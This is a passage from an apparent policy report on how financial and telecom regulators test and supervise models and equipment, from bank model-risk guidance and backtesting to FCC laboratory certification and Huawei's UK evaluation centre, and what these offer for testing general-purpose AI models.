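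Bailey set out the argument more fully on 30 September. As Ingham (2026) summarises it in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, he argued that the most advanced models are helping to improve themselves, and that if nobody can intervene, a model increasingly governs its own development. People can intervene effectively only if they understand how the model behaves, so he said governments should start with rigorous testing before and after deployment. Formal regulation might follow later, but he did not think it was the right place to start. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, adds that he wanted an agreed way for regulators and policymakers to test such models and intervene.

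The premise was now stated more firmly than in June, when the Bank's committee saw early signs that AI was helping to build AI but called fully autonomous self-improvement unproven.

Bailey had earlier warned that rules introduced too early may miss their target or distort the technology, while rules introduced too late may come after things are out of control (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The pace of AISI's work supports the first concern. A law passed in early April that used The Last Ones as the test for a dangerous model would have looked out of date by the end of the year.

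But testing needs some rules of its own. The White House's request, reported six days earlier, had just shown that AISI can't insist on seeing a model. It also can't stop a release. Bailey's own institution doesn't rely on persuasion alone. He told MPs in July that its supervisors sometimes raise a bank's capital requirement when the bank can't show that it manages risk properly. His order of work makes sense for detailed standards, which need evidence. It is less convincing for the basic powers to obtain a model and delay its release, because testers may need the power to obtain a model before they can gather any evidence.

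### Two American channels

On 18 March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will support USAi, a platform on which federal agencies can try out and adopt AI. GSA expects to receive testing tools, help choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and advice on hands-on tests in real federal work. The two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

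This channel mainly gives agencies methods for evaluating AI programs they might buy. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates American medicines, could use a checklist to choose a program that summarises documents for its own staff. The agreement does not give it test results for programs that hospitals have bought, or any new power over the hospitals or developers.

Even so, the methods may suit sector regulators better than most hacking results do. An agency that tests a model on its own documents and has its own staff judge the answers is doing roughly what the hospital should do with its patients' notes. A regulator that had once tested a model this way as a customer would be better able to judge whether a hospital had done it properly.

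The other channel, the joint test team, is older and more secretive. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its first members, including government weapons scientists, came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and jointly assess dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

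It is unclear whether the TRAINS taskforce still operates. The institute's new remit of June 2025 requires it to carry out evaluations with several of the same departments, so the work may well have continued even if the taskforce did not. The taskforce's founding members did not include a bank supervisor, the telecom regulator or the medicines regulator. Homeland security officials help protect banks and telephone networks and could pass on warnings, but regulators would then receive conclusions with little of the evidence.

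The GSA agreement serves the government as a customer, and TRAINS helped it defend against attack, but neither channel was designed to help regulators supervise firms.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where they discuss digital technology, in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The forum has no legal powers of its own. Its members publish joint research, including a 2022 paper on auditing algorithms, and in 2024 they began a pilot service that gave innovators a single answer to questions involving more than one regulator.

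These activities help regulators agree with one another and help firms understand the rules. The forum does not run a model-testing laboratory, and it is unclear whether AISI sends it unpublished results. Its membership is also narrow. The phone company's regulator and the FCA are members, but the medicines regulator and the PRA are not.

Bailey did not mention the forum in his seven-page letter about Mythos and its successors. The financial authorities worked through CMORG, which brought together the banks and NCSC and already dealt with cyberattacks. That was sensible for an urgent threat to one sector, but Bailey also wrote that finance depends on energy and telecoms, and CMORG has no authority over either. If the forum added the missing regulators and employed a few people who could interpret the tests, it would be a natural place for AISI to explain a result once to several regulators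 and hear what each still needed to know.

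## How financial supervisors check banks' models

Bank supervisors leave most of the testing of a bank's models to the bank, then check how well the bank did it. When a bank builds a model to predict which borrowers will default, for example, its developers test it first. A separate team at the bank then validates it, looking for errors and for conditions in which it would fail. The supervisor's examiners read the validation report, question both teams and decide how far to trust the result. If the bank wants to use the model to help set its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, European and British supervisors must also approve it first.

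The method depends on validators who can reject a model. In January 2012 the office at JPMorgan that invested the bank's spare cash adopted a new model of its possible daily losses, and its reported risk fell by about half. According to the bank's report a year later, the validators had approved the model under time pressure. Staff ran it through spreadsheets they updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated how much prices were moving. The office lost at least $6.2 billion that year. A Senate investigation also criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, for not following up the breaches of risk limits that JPMorgan had reported to it.

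### The American guidance

SR 11-7 was the standard American text on model validation for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which describes validation in three parts.

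To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and the judgements its developers made. For example, they might ask whether a model built on loans from years of low interest rates will work when rates are high. If the theory behind a model is hard to examine, they can compare the model with another or estimate which inputs drove a result.

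In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's output with what happened. If a model assigned each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If 45 default, someone needs to investigate the difference.

Ongoing monitoring continues these checks while the model is in use, because customers, products and markets change.

All of this requires what the guidance calls "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. These experts need technical knowledge, independence from the developers, and enough standing in the bank to be taken seriously. An analyst's review doesn't meet this standard if it finds a serious flaw but the head of trading overrules it.

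SR 26-2 keeps most of the substance of SR 11-7 but gives banks more discretion. According to Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy that advises banks on model risk management, SR 11-7 was comparatively prescriptive, while SR 26-2 emphasizes practices suited to each bank's risks. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the timing vary with the model and its use. It also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank considers extra controls. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

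SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself, and it says that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. However, a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could therefore still act if an unchecked lending model put the bank in danger.

SR 11-7 was labelled guidance but had more force in practice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. Schwab and colleagues recognised that a supervisor's questions can be enough to give guidance force. American examiners can still question banks about their models, but they have given up one of the usual consequences of a bad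 answer.

### The British version

The Bank of England's equivalent is SS1/23, which its supervisory arm, the PRA, published in May 2023 and brought into effect a year later. This supervisory statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking their risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

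SS1/23 is also guidance, but the PRA presents it as what it expects of banks and does not promise to withhold criticism. It also defines models more broadly than SR 26-2, which covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. SS1/23 includes methods with qualitative output, which can reasonably include a chatbot's written answer. A British supervisor could therefore use the ordinary model-risk principles to ask a bank how it validated its loan assistant.

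### Where the specialists sit

Most examiners are generalists. They know the bank's managers and balance sheet, but few could rebuild a trading model. Large supervisors therefore keep a central pool of quantitative specialists who join the generalists when a model needs closer attention.

The OCC's specialists are mainly economists. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, directs questions to the agency's chief economist. The Federal Reserve has quantitative staff in Washington and at its regional banks, including a Richmond Fed group in Charlotte, North Carolina, that works on large banks elsewhere. The Fed also builds its own models and uses them in its annual stress test to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. It can then compare a bank's estimate with an independent one.

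The European Central Bank (ECB) separates everyday supervision from model inspections. A joint team of ECB and national staff supervises each large bank throughout the year. For an inspection, a different team of ECB and national specialists visits the bank, studies the model's documentation, analyses the data and questions the people who built and validated the model. The inspectors report the faults they find, and the ECB decides whether the bank may use the model and on what conditions. It can require the bank to hold more capital until it has fixed the model.

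Headcounts for these pools are hard to find, but the ECB's largest inspection programme gives an idea of their scale. It included about 200 investigations, mostly between 2017 and 2019. If each took five people twelve weeks, which is only an assumption, the programme would have used 12,000 person-weeks, or about 90 full-time specialists for three years. That is not far from the size of AISI's technical staff.

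These pools resemble a hub and its spokes inside a single organisation. The generalist knows which models matter to the bank, and the specialist knows how to find the models' faults. Unlike AISI, both also have the legal power to make a bank show them its own code, data and validation reports.

### Counting the bad days

Supervisors hardly need specialists to check one kind of model, which banks use each day to estimate how much they could lose the next day by trading in financial markets. Banks usually set a 99% limit, a loss that they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a simple check of these limits. The bank counts how many times its actual loss exceeded that day's limit over 250 trading days, about a year.

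A correct model should produce 250 × 0.01, or 2.5 breaches, on average. Chance alone will produce more in some years, so the committee divided the possible counts into three zones. The table gives the probability of landing in each zone for a correct model and for a model whose limits are exceeded on 2% of days. It assumes that breaches are independent.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Correct model | Model with twice the proper breach rate | Increase in the capital multiplier |
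|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% | None |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% | 13–28% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3% | One third |

A correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches in a year, so a yellow result needs an explanation but doesn't prove a fault. A red result is much stronger evidence of one, because a correct model would produce a red result only about once in 4,000 years of trading. The test's weakness is that faulty models can get a green result. A model whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green result after one year.

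The test also ignores the size of each breach. A bank that exceeded its limit by £1 million on each of three days gets the same result as one that exceeded it by £1 billion. Breaches tend to cluster, because one crisis can produce several in a week. When markets fell in March 2020, many banks had more breaches, and supervisors including the ECB reduced the effect on capital requirements.

Even with these faults, the back-test is a useful check that takes little effort. The bank already calculates its limit and records its profit or loss every day. The supervisor can check the count without knowing how the model works, or even seeing it. This is possible because the model makes a numerical prediction that can be compared with the market result within a day, without anyone having to grade it, and because the exercise repeats 250 times a year.

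Credit models are harder to check this way. Suppose a bank has 1,000 very safe borrowers and estimates that each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year, so it expects one default. If the true chance is twice as high, the bank will still see one default or none about 41% of the time. The mistake could take many years to notice, and a recession in the meantime might change the true rate.

### What supervisors found when they looked

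The ECB began its targeted review of internal models in 2016, soon after it took over supervising the euro area's largest banks. National supervisors had approved most of the models years earlier. The ECB's inspectors examined models at 65 banks and reported more than 5,000 findings, some of them serious. According to the ECB's final report of April 2021, the review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it examined. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, adjusted for how risky each is, and the bank's minimum capital rises in proportion to them.

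The banks' own validation teams were supposed to have caught the faults that inspectors found, so the 5,000 findings are good evidence that a second check by outsiders is worth having. Some of the problems may not have made the models less accurate, because inspectors also recorded gaps in documentation and departures from the rules.

Supervisors can also find suspicious models by giving every bank the same problem. In an exercise that the Basel Committee published in January 2013, fifteen banks calculated the risk of identical hypothetical trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the resulting capital requirement ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. Differences in customers could not explain this gap, but some of it came from supervisors' choices rather than the banks' models.

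The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, has since made such comparisons a regular exercise. Banks with approved models report their results for common portfolios, and national supervisors investigate the outliers. The EBA's early work showed why common portfolios are useful. In February 2013 it compared 89 banks' real balance sheets and attributed about half of the differences in their capital requirements to the mix of their assets and how widely they used models. The rest could have come from differences in how risky their borrowers were or from models that gave lower estimates of the same risk, and the EBA couldn't separate the two using balance sheets alone.

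A small central team can make these comparisons without access to the models' code. But they identify the unusual model, which isn't always the wrong one. If most banks make the same mistake, the careful bank will be the outlier, and its supervisor may press it to join the majority.

### When a low estimate pays

A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, so its developers have a reason to prefer an optimistic model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) looks for this effect in German loan records. Germany introduced model-based capital rules in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. The paper could therefore compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the older, simpler rules, sometimes at the same bank.

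A 2016 version of the paper found that the models used for regulation underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans that banks made under the model-based rules defaulted more often and lost more money, yet they carried lower capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that the loan officers knew about a risk that the capital models did not show. Underreporting of risk was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

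This evidence comes from one country and one rule change, but American research is consistent with it. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared different banks' estimates for the same shared loans and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that after a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its own limits more often in the following quarter.

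The bank has a less direct incentive to be optimistic about the loan assistant, because a favorable report on a chatbot doesn't reduce the capital the bank must hold. But the bank may still want to launch it quickly, and the supplier wants to sell it. A supervisor who reads only the bank's tests would therefore have some reason to worry about how the test questions were chosen.

### A limit on how much a model can save

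Supervisors can't inspect every model closely enough to rule out such behaviour, so the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 on a backstop called the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with regulators' standard formulas. The total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard figure.

For example, if the standard formulas give £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, it then needs £5.8 billion of capital instead of £4.8 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in January 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030.

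The floor protects against a badly optimistic model that nobody has caught. But it treats an honest bank with very safe customers the same as a dishonest bank with ordinary ones, and a bank already at the floor gains little from improving its model. It also needs a standard formula to compare against, and regulators have none for how a loan assistant should talk to a widow about her late husband's mortgage. The nearest substitute would be a limit on what the assistant may do, such as a rule that only a human can change a repayment plan.

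### Generative AI falls outside SR 26-2

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, so it applies to the bank's credit score but not to its loan assistant. The agencies say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything excluded.

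There are good reasons for the exclusion. SR 11-7 suited statistical models with numerical inputs and outputs, and the American Banker article accepts that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing sensible uses. The article objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It adds that AI agents often work in groups, with one agent's output becoming the next one's input, whereas SR 11-7 was written for individual models with named owners.

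In the April bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would soon publish a request for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. It was still only a plan when the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) summarised the OCC's spring risk report, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. Five federal agencies had already asked the industry in March 2021 how banks managed AI risks and whether they wanted the rules clarified, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021).

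By June, supervisors were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

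State supervisors oversee about 79% of American banks, many of them too small to be the main audience for SR 26-2. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the supervisors' umbrella group had also published questions for examiners, documents to request and a way of ranking risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had tools they could use.

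The most substantial federal reply was the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice issued on 4 November. The notice concerns ordinary AI, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence" for government use. The OCC (2026) issued it with a framework for examiners that has sixteen components, including testing, suppliers and independent challenge. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

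Examiners are expected to focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Focusing on risk is a sensible way to ration scarce specialists.

The framework is no more binding than the guidance it supplements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and banks may adapt the amount and independence of their checks when a model gives varying answers or its supplier keeps updating it. Independent checks are hardest, and arguably most useful, under these conditions.

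The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to formally criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was mainly concerned about AI-enabled attacks, but the same policies apply when an examiner finds a badly tested chatbot.

### Can each bank validate its own use?

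Banks can reasonably reply that they need to know only whether a general-purpose model works in their product, not everything it can do. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the government that the old guidance remained an effective foundation even as banks adopted AI. Six months later the agencies excluded generative AI from the successor guidance, but a bank can still follow the method voluntarily. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must deal with these risks whether or not regulators issue detailed guidance.

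The bank's validators can still assess much of the loan assistant's conceptual soundness. They can study the instructions the bank gave it, the documents it looks up, and the point at which it passes a customer to a human, but they can't examine the underlying model in the same way. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods from a bank. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand the design, development data and performance of a supplier's model, which is reasonable for a credit score with twenty inputs but hardly possible for a general-purpose model.

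Outcomes analysis is possible too, but market data can't show whether the assistant's answers were right. Somebody must judge whether it quoted the right interest rate and whether it noticed that a customer was in distress. Suppose 2% of its conversations contain a serious error, and a new version from the supplier raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would have to check about 3,800 conversations before the update and 3,800 after it. At fifteen minutes each, that is about 1,900 hours of work, roughly a year for one employee. An automatic marker would cost far less, but the bank would have to validate it.

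Updates also complicate monitoring. A bank decides when to change its own credit model and can validate the new one first, but a supplier may change a general-purpose model on its own timetable or withdraw the version the bank has tested. A large bank might negotiate a fixed version and advance notice, but a small one has less bargaining power. The Consumer Bankers Association (2026) and other trade groups raised the problem of bargaining with suppliers in a report on a May roundtable, which also describes a shift from validating models in advance to managing risk in real time.

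Real-time management works only if the bank can stop the product. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, reported on a study by Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in the result because it sells compliance software to banks. Even if the true share is half the reported 72%, many banks would struggle to act quickly on a fault they detected.

Using a supplier's model weakens effective challenge most of all. The bank's validators may have the expertise and the independence, but they have no authority at the company that trained the model. They can persuade their own bank to add a safeguard, restrict the product or choose another supplier, but they need the supplier's agreement to get the model corrected.

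So the reply is good for the parts of the product that the bank controls and for errors common enough to appear in a sample, but much weaker for rare failures and for faults in the underlying model. It also doesn't address the danger that many banks share one fault. SR 26-2 tells a bank to consider models that depend on the same data or methods, but a bank can do this only for its own models. If thirty banks each validate a loan assistant built on the same general-purpose model, it may be that every report is satisfactory even though all the banks mistreat the same unusual kind of customer.

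A supervisor could adapt the EBA's exercises to compare assistants across banks. It could send every bank profiles of the same few hundred imaginary borrowers, collect the assistants' answers and investigate the ones that stand out. The supervisor would need people to write the profiles and mark the answers, but would not need access to any model's weights. The comparison would miss a fault that every assistant shares unless the markers knew the right answer independently.

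Getting the supplier to fix such a fault is a separate problem. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a joint proposal in September on how banks should manage outside suppliers, and its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) later gave the public more time to respond. Such guidance influences suppliers through the banks. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives American supervisors a more direct route by letting them examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Congress had bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, and it is uncertain how far the act would let an examiner inspect a general-purpose model that a bank rents along with millions of other customers.

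## How telecom regulators divide testing from enforcement

American telecom law applies to the product itself, whereas bank supervisors reach AI suppliers mainly through the banks that buy from them. No company may sell a phone or a wireless camera in the United States until someone has shown that its radio stays within limits set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC leaves nearly all of this testing to private laboratories. In Britain, by contrast, one public body supplies the technical knowledge for telephone network security and another enforces the law.

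### How a phone gets approved

The manufacturer picks a laboratory, pays it and sends it samples. The laboratory measures how strongly the phone transmits, how much of its signal strays onto other frequencies, and how much radio energy the user's head absorbs. The American limit on absorption is 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over a gram of tissue. A phone measured at 1.2 meets the limit, and another competent laboratory using the same method should get nearly the same figure.

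The laboratory's report then goes to a certification body, usually a private company, which decides whether to approve the phone and sends its evidence to the FCC. Accreditation bodies reassess the laboratories and certifiers at least every two years. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) counts 603 recognised laboratories and 39 certifiers, 23 of them in the United States. NIST, the parent of CAISI, designates the American certifiers and runs one of the four programmes that accredit American laboratories, so it has long experience of vetting private testers. Suppliers of some equipment that is less likely to cause interference can declare that it complies without using an accredited laboratory.

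*FCC Certification Market 2025*, an industry count by IB-Lenhardt, which has its own certification business, reports 43,131 certifications in 2025. That is about 170 every working day, far more than an ordinary-sized government laboratory could handle.

The FCC's own laboratory, in Columbia, Maryland, writes detailed test methods and reviews the harder cases. *Introduction*, a presentation to certifiers (Kifle, 2023), lists facilities there for testing interference, users' exposure to radio energy and compatibility with hearing aids, and another for research on very high frequencies. When a product uses technology for which test methods are not yet mature, the certifier must ask the laboratory for guidance before approving it. This review typically takes two to six weeks.

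A headcount for the laboratory alone is hard to find, but its workload suggests its size. The FCC's 2026 order gives two figures for these reviews in 2025, 1,202 and about 3,369, without explaining the difference. The FCC expects to save its engineers about four days on each application that skips the review. If every review took four days, the smaller number would occupy about 21 full-time engineers and the larger about 60. On either figure, the government's engineers reviewed fewer than one in ten of the products that private firms approved.

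### Twenty-three laboratories lose recognition

The FCC (2026) proposed returning to its pre-2015 policy of accepting tests only from laboratories in the United States and in countries that had agreed to recognise American laboratories. In 2015 it began accepting tests from laboratories elsewhere, including many in China, close to the factories. In 2024 American laboratories tested 3.6% of newly certified devices, and laboratories in countries with recognition agreements tested another 12.5%. Chinese laboratories' share reached 82% in 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026).

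In May 2025 the FCC barred any laboratory, certifier or accreditor in which a company or government on certain American security lists holds a stake of 10% or more. The order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025), also requires laboratories, certifiers and accreditors to disclose every stake of 5% or more. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost their recognition or failed to obtain it. They include ventures that carry the names of UL, an American testing company, and TÜV Rheinland, a German one, so a laboratory's brand did not reliably show who controlled it.

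The FCC was worried that a hostile government could use a laboratory to approve insecure equipment, or to steal designs that the laboratory sees months before a product goes on sale. Its public evidence of theft is thin. The 2026 order cites a report that Chinese phone makers copied the iPhone's face recognition surprisingly fast, but doesn't trace the copying to a laboratory. The system did have a gap, however, because accreditors check whether a laboratory is competent and impartial under international standards, and they had not considered national security.

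A laboratory can also be untrustworthy for commercial reasons, whoever owns it. In 2026 the FCC began proceedings against SLG-CPC Test Laboratory in Dongguan, China, which had admitted submitting numerous reports with data copied from other reports. Copying a result costs less than measuring one, and a manufacturer that wants results quickly may not object.

Certifiers are supposed to catch such cases by retesting a sample of the products they have approved, with a benchmark of 5%. If a laboratory faked its reports on 20 devices and certifiers retested a random 5%, they would have a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 20, and they would still have to notice the fraud. The FCC acknowledges that most retested devices go back to the laboratory that first tested them. This is a poor way to catch a dishonest laboratory, or an honest one that repeats its mistakes. The FCC has asked the public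 whether a different laboratory should do some of the retesting. For now, it has decided to let certifiers keep reviewing tests by laboratories that share their owner.

When the FCC handed approvals to private certifiers in 1998, it expected to move its staff from paperwork to enforcement. Foreign companies have made enforcement difficult. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum fine against a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras for false statements in its application. The agency says such companies have escaped accountability by exploiting the international rules on delivering legal papers.

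In October 2026 the commissioners went further and voted to exclude every laboratory in countries without a reciprocal agreement, including China. The vote was unanimous (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*), but the ban does not take effect until December 2028. A regulator can drop one bad laboratory in weeks, but it needs longer to exclude the laboratories that do most of the testing. Laboratories outside China tested at most 18% of new devices in 2025, so unless China signs an agreement, they will have to test more than five times as many to maintain the present volume.

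### An adviser beside an enforcer

Britain's *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* requires phone and internet companies to find and reduce the security risks in their networks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, must seek to ensure that they do. NCSC, the cyber defence authority, gives technical advice but cannot fine anyone. If a particular supplier seems to endanger national security, ministers decide whether to restrict its equipment. Ofcom said in a joint statement with NCSC on the bill that its role in those cases would be to collect information when ministers asked for it.

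Ofcom can order a company to carry out specified tests or have someone else do so. It can also interview staff, inspect premises, and fine a company up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaking its security duties. Ofcom's *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003* sets out how it will use these powers. A company can also take part in TBEST, a scheme where it hires specialists to attack its network as a real intruder would. Ofcom's *Our network security and network resilience work* describes TBEST as a partnership with the government and the NCSC.

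Ofcom can therefore require a difficult test without employing the people to run it. It needs staff who can choose the right test and understand the report, and it can ask NCSC about anything they can't answer. AISI has the technical staff but can't require tests, and Ofcom's power covers the companies that run networks, not the developers of general-purpose models. If the phone company in the opening example connected its help-line agent to its network controls, Ofcom could probably make it test whether an outsider could reach those controls through the agent.

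Phone companies may be guarded with NCSC if they expect it to pass their answers to an enforcer, and AI developers might be guarded with AISI for the same reason. British law reduces this problem by requiring phone companies to report significant security incidents to Ofcom anyway. Parliament could do the same for AI by requiring developers to report serious dangers straight to an enforcer, so that less would depend on what AISI passed on.

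Ofcom and NCSC promise in their joint statement to work together openly, but information can pass more easily from Ofcom to NCSC than back. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to the intelligence services for use in their work, and NCSC is part of one of them, GCHQ. GCHQ may disclose information only for its own functions or for criminal proceedings. The joint statement doesn't entitle Ofcom to see everything NCSC knows, and an enforcer may struggle to justify a fine using evidence it can't show the company.

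The government has also built the UK Telecoms Lab, where suppliers and phone companies can test equipment before they install it. The science department set up the lab in Solihull, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, runs it, according to NPL's *UK Telecoms Lab*. *Location unveiled for Government's £80m UK Telecoms Lab* (2023) reported a plan for up to 50 skilled jobs by March 2025. The contract to set up the laboratory and run it for a year is listed at £18.3 million on Find a Tender, the official procurement site.

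NPL's *UK Telecoms Lab Skills Portal* notes that the laboratory's recommendations are not mandatory. A phone company may buy equipment the laboratory has criticised, but it remains responsible for its network's security, and Ofcom can ask it to justify the choice. An AI hub without legal powers could influence a bank or a hospital in the same way, provided the sector regulator knew what the hub had found.

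### Huawei's code in Banbury

British phone companies had bought a great deal of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and officials feared that it might contain backdoors. Fortune (2019) reports that Huawei agreed in 2010 to set up a laboratory, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, where the British could examine its products. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019) explains that the centre was in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearance and could read the company's source code.

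In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government set up an oversight board the next year. The head of the NCSC later chaired it, and its members included officials, phone companies and Huawei. Outside auditors checked each year whether Huawei's evaluation centre was independent enough of the company.

In 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible. One program for mobile base stations contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, so an engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in another. The South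 China Morning Post quotes the board's conclusion that it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, as Converge Digest reported, and said it had seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan to improve. A year later the board found sustained progress on individual faults but no overall improvement during 2020 towards the software quality that NCSC expected (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

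These reports are good evidence that testers paid by a supplier can be frank, at least when a government expert chairs the board that oversees them and publishes its conclusions. They are weaker evidence of how Huawei compared with its competitors. Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so Huawei may have looked worse partly because testers had examined its code.

The centre could find faults but could not make Huawei fix them. In July 2020 ministers told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. A decade of inspection informed the decision, but the immediate reason was a new set of American sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers and make its products harder to assess.

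### Was it the right code?

The centre also struggled to prove that the code it had inspected was the code in British networks. Phone companies install a binary, the machine code that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The natural check is to compile the inspected source code and compare the result with the installed file. A computer can do this by comparing the files' fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from their contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing a single character almost certainly changes it.

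This works only if the same source code always produces the same binary, and Huawei's often did not. A compiler may insert the time of day or the names of folders on the programmer's computer, so two builds of the same code can differ in many places even if nobody has tampered with them. An inspector who finds a difference must then work out whether it is harmless or a back door. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes NCSC's aim that all Huawei products in Britain should have "repeatable builds". It also reports that Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies, which made it even harder to know what was in a finished product. Huawei made progress on matching the files in 2020, about ten years after the centre opened.

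Part of this would be easier with an AI model, because its weights are already a finished set of files and an evaluator who holds a copy can calculate its fingerprint without compiling anything. But a bank that rents the model receives only answers from the developer's servers, so it can't calculate the fingerprint itself. Somebody would have to inspect the servers, or the developer would need secure chips that report which file they are running. Even then, a match would cover only the weights. The developer could still change the safeguards or the standing instructions, and the bank would then be using a system that AISI had not tested as a whole.

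### What would work for AI

The missing pass mark is only one of the differences between testing a phone's radio and testing a general-purpose model.

| | A phone's radio | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | A fixed physical limit, such as 1.6 watts per kilogram | None agreed for most tests |
| Method | Detailed, and stable for years | Depends on prompts, tools and computing budget, and dates quickly |
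| Two good testers | Should get nearly the same figure | May get very different scores |
| After approval | Rules specify which changes need new tests | The developer may change the model, its instructions or its safeguards at any time |

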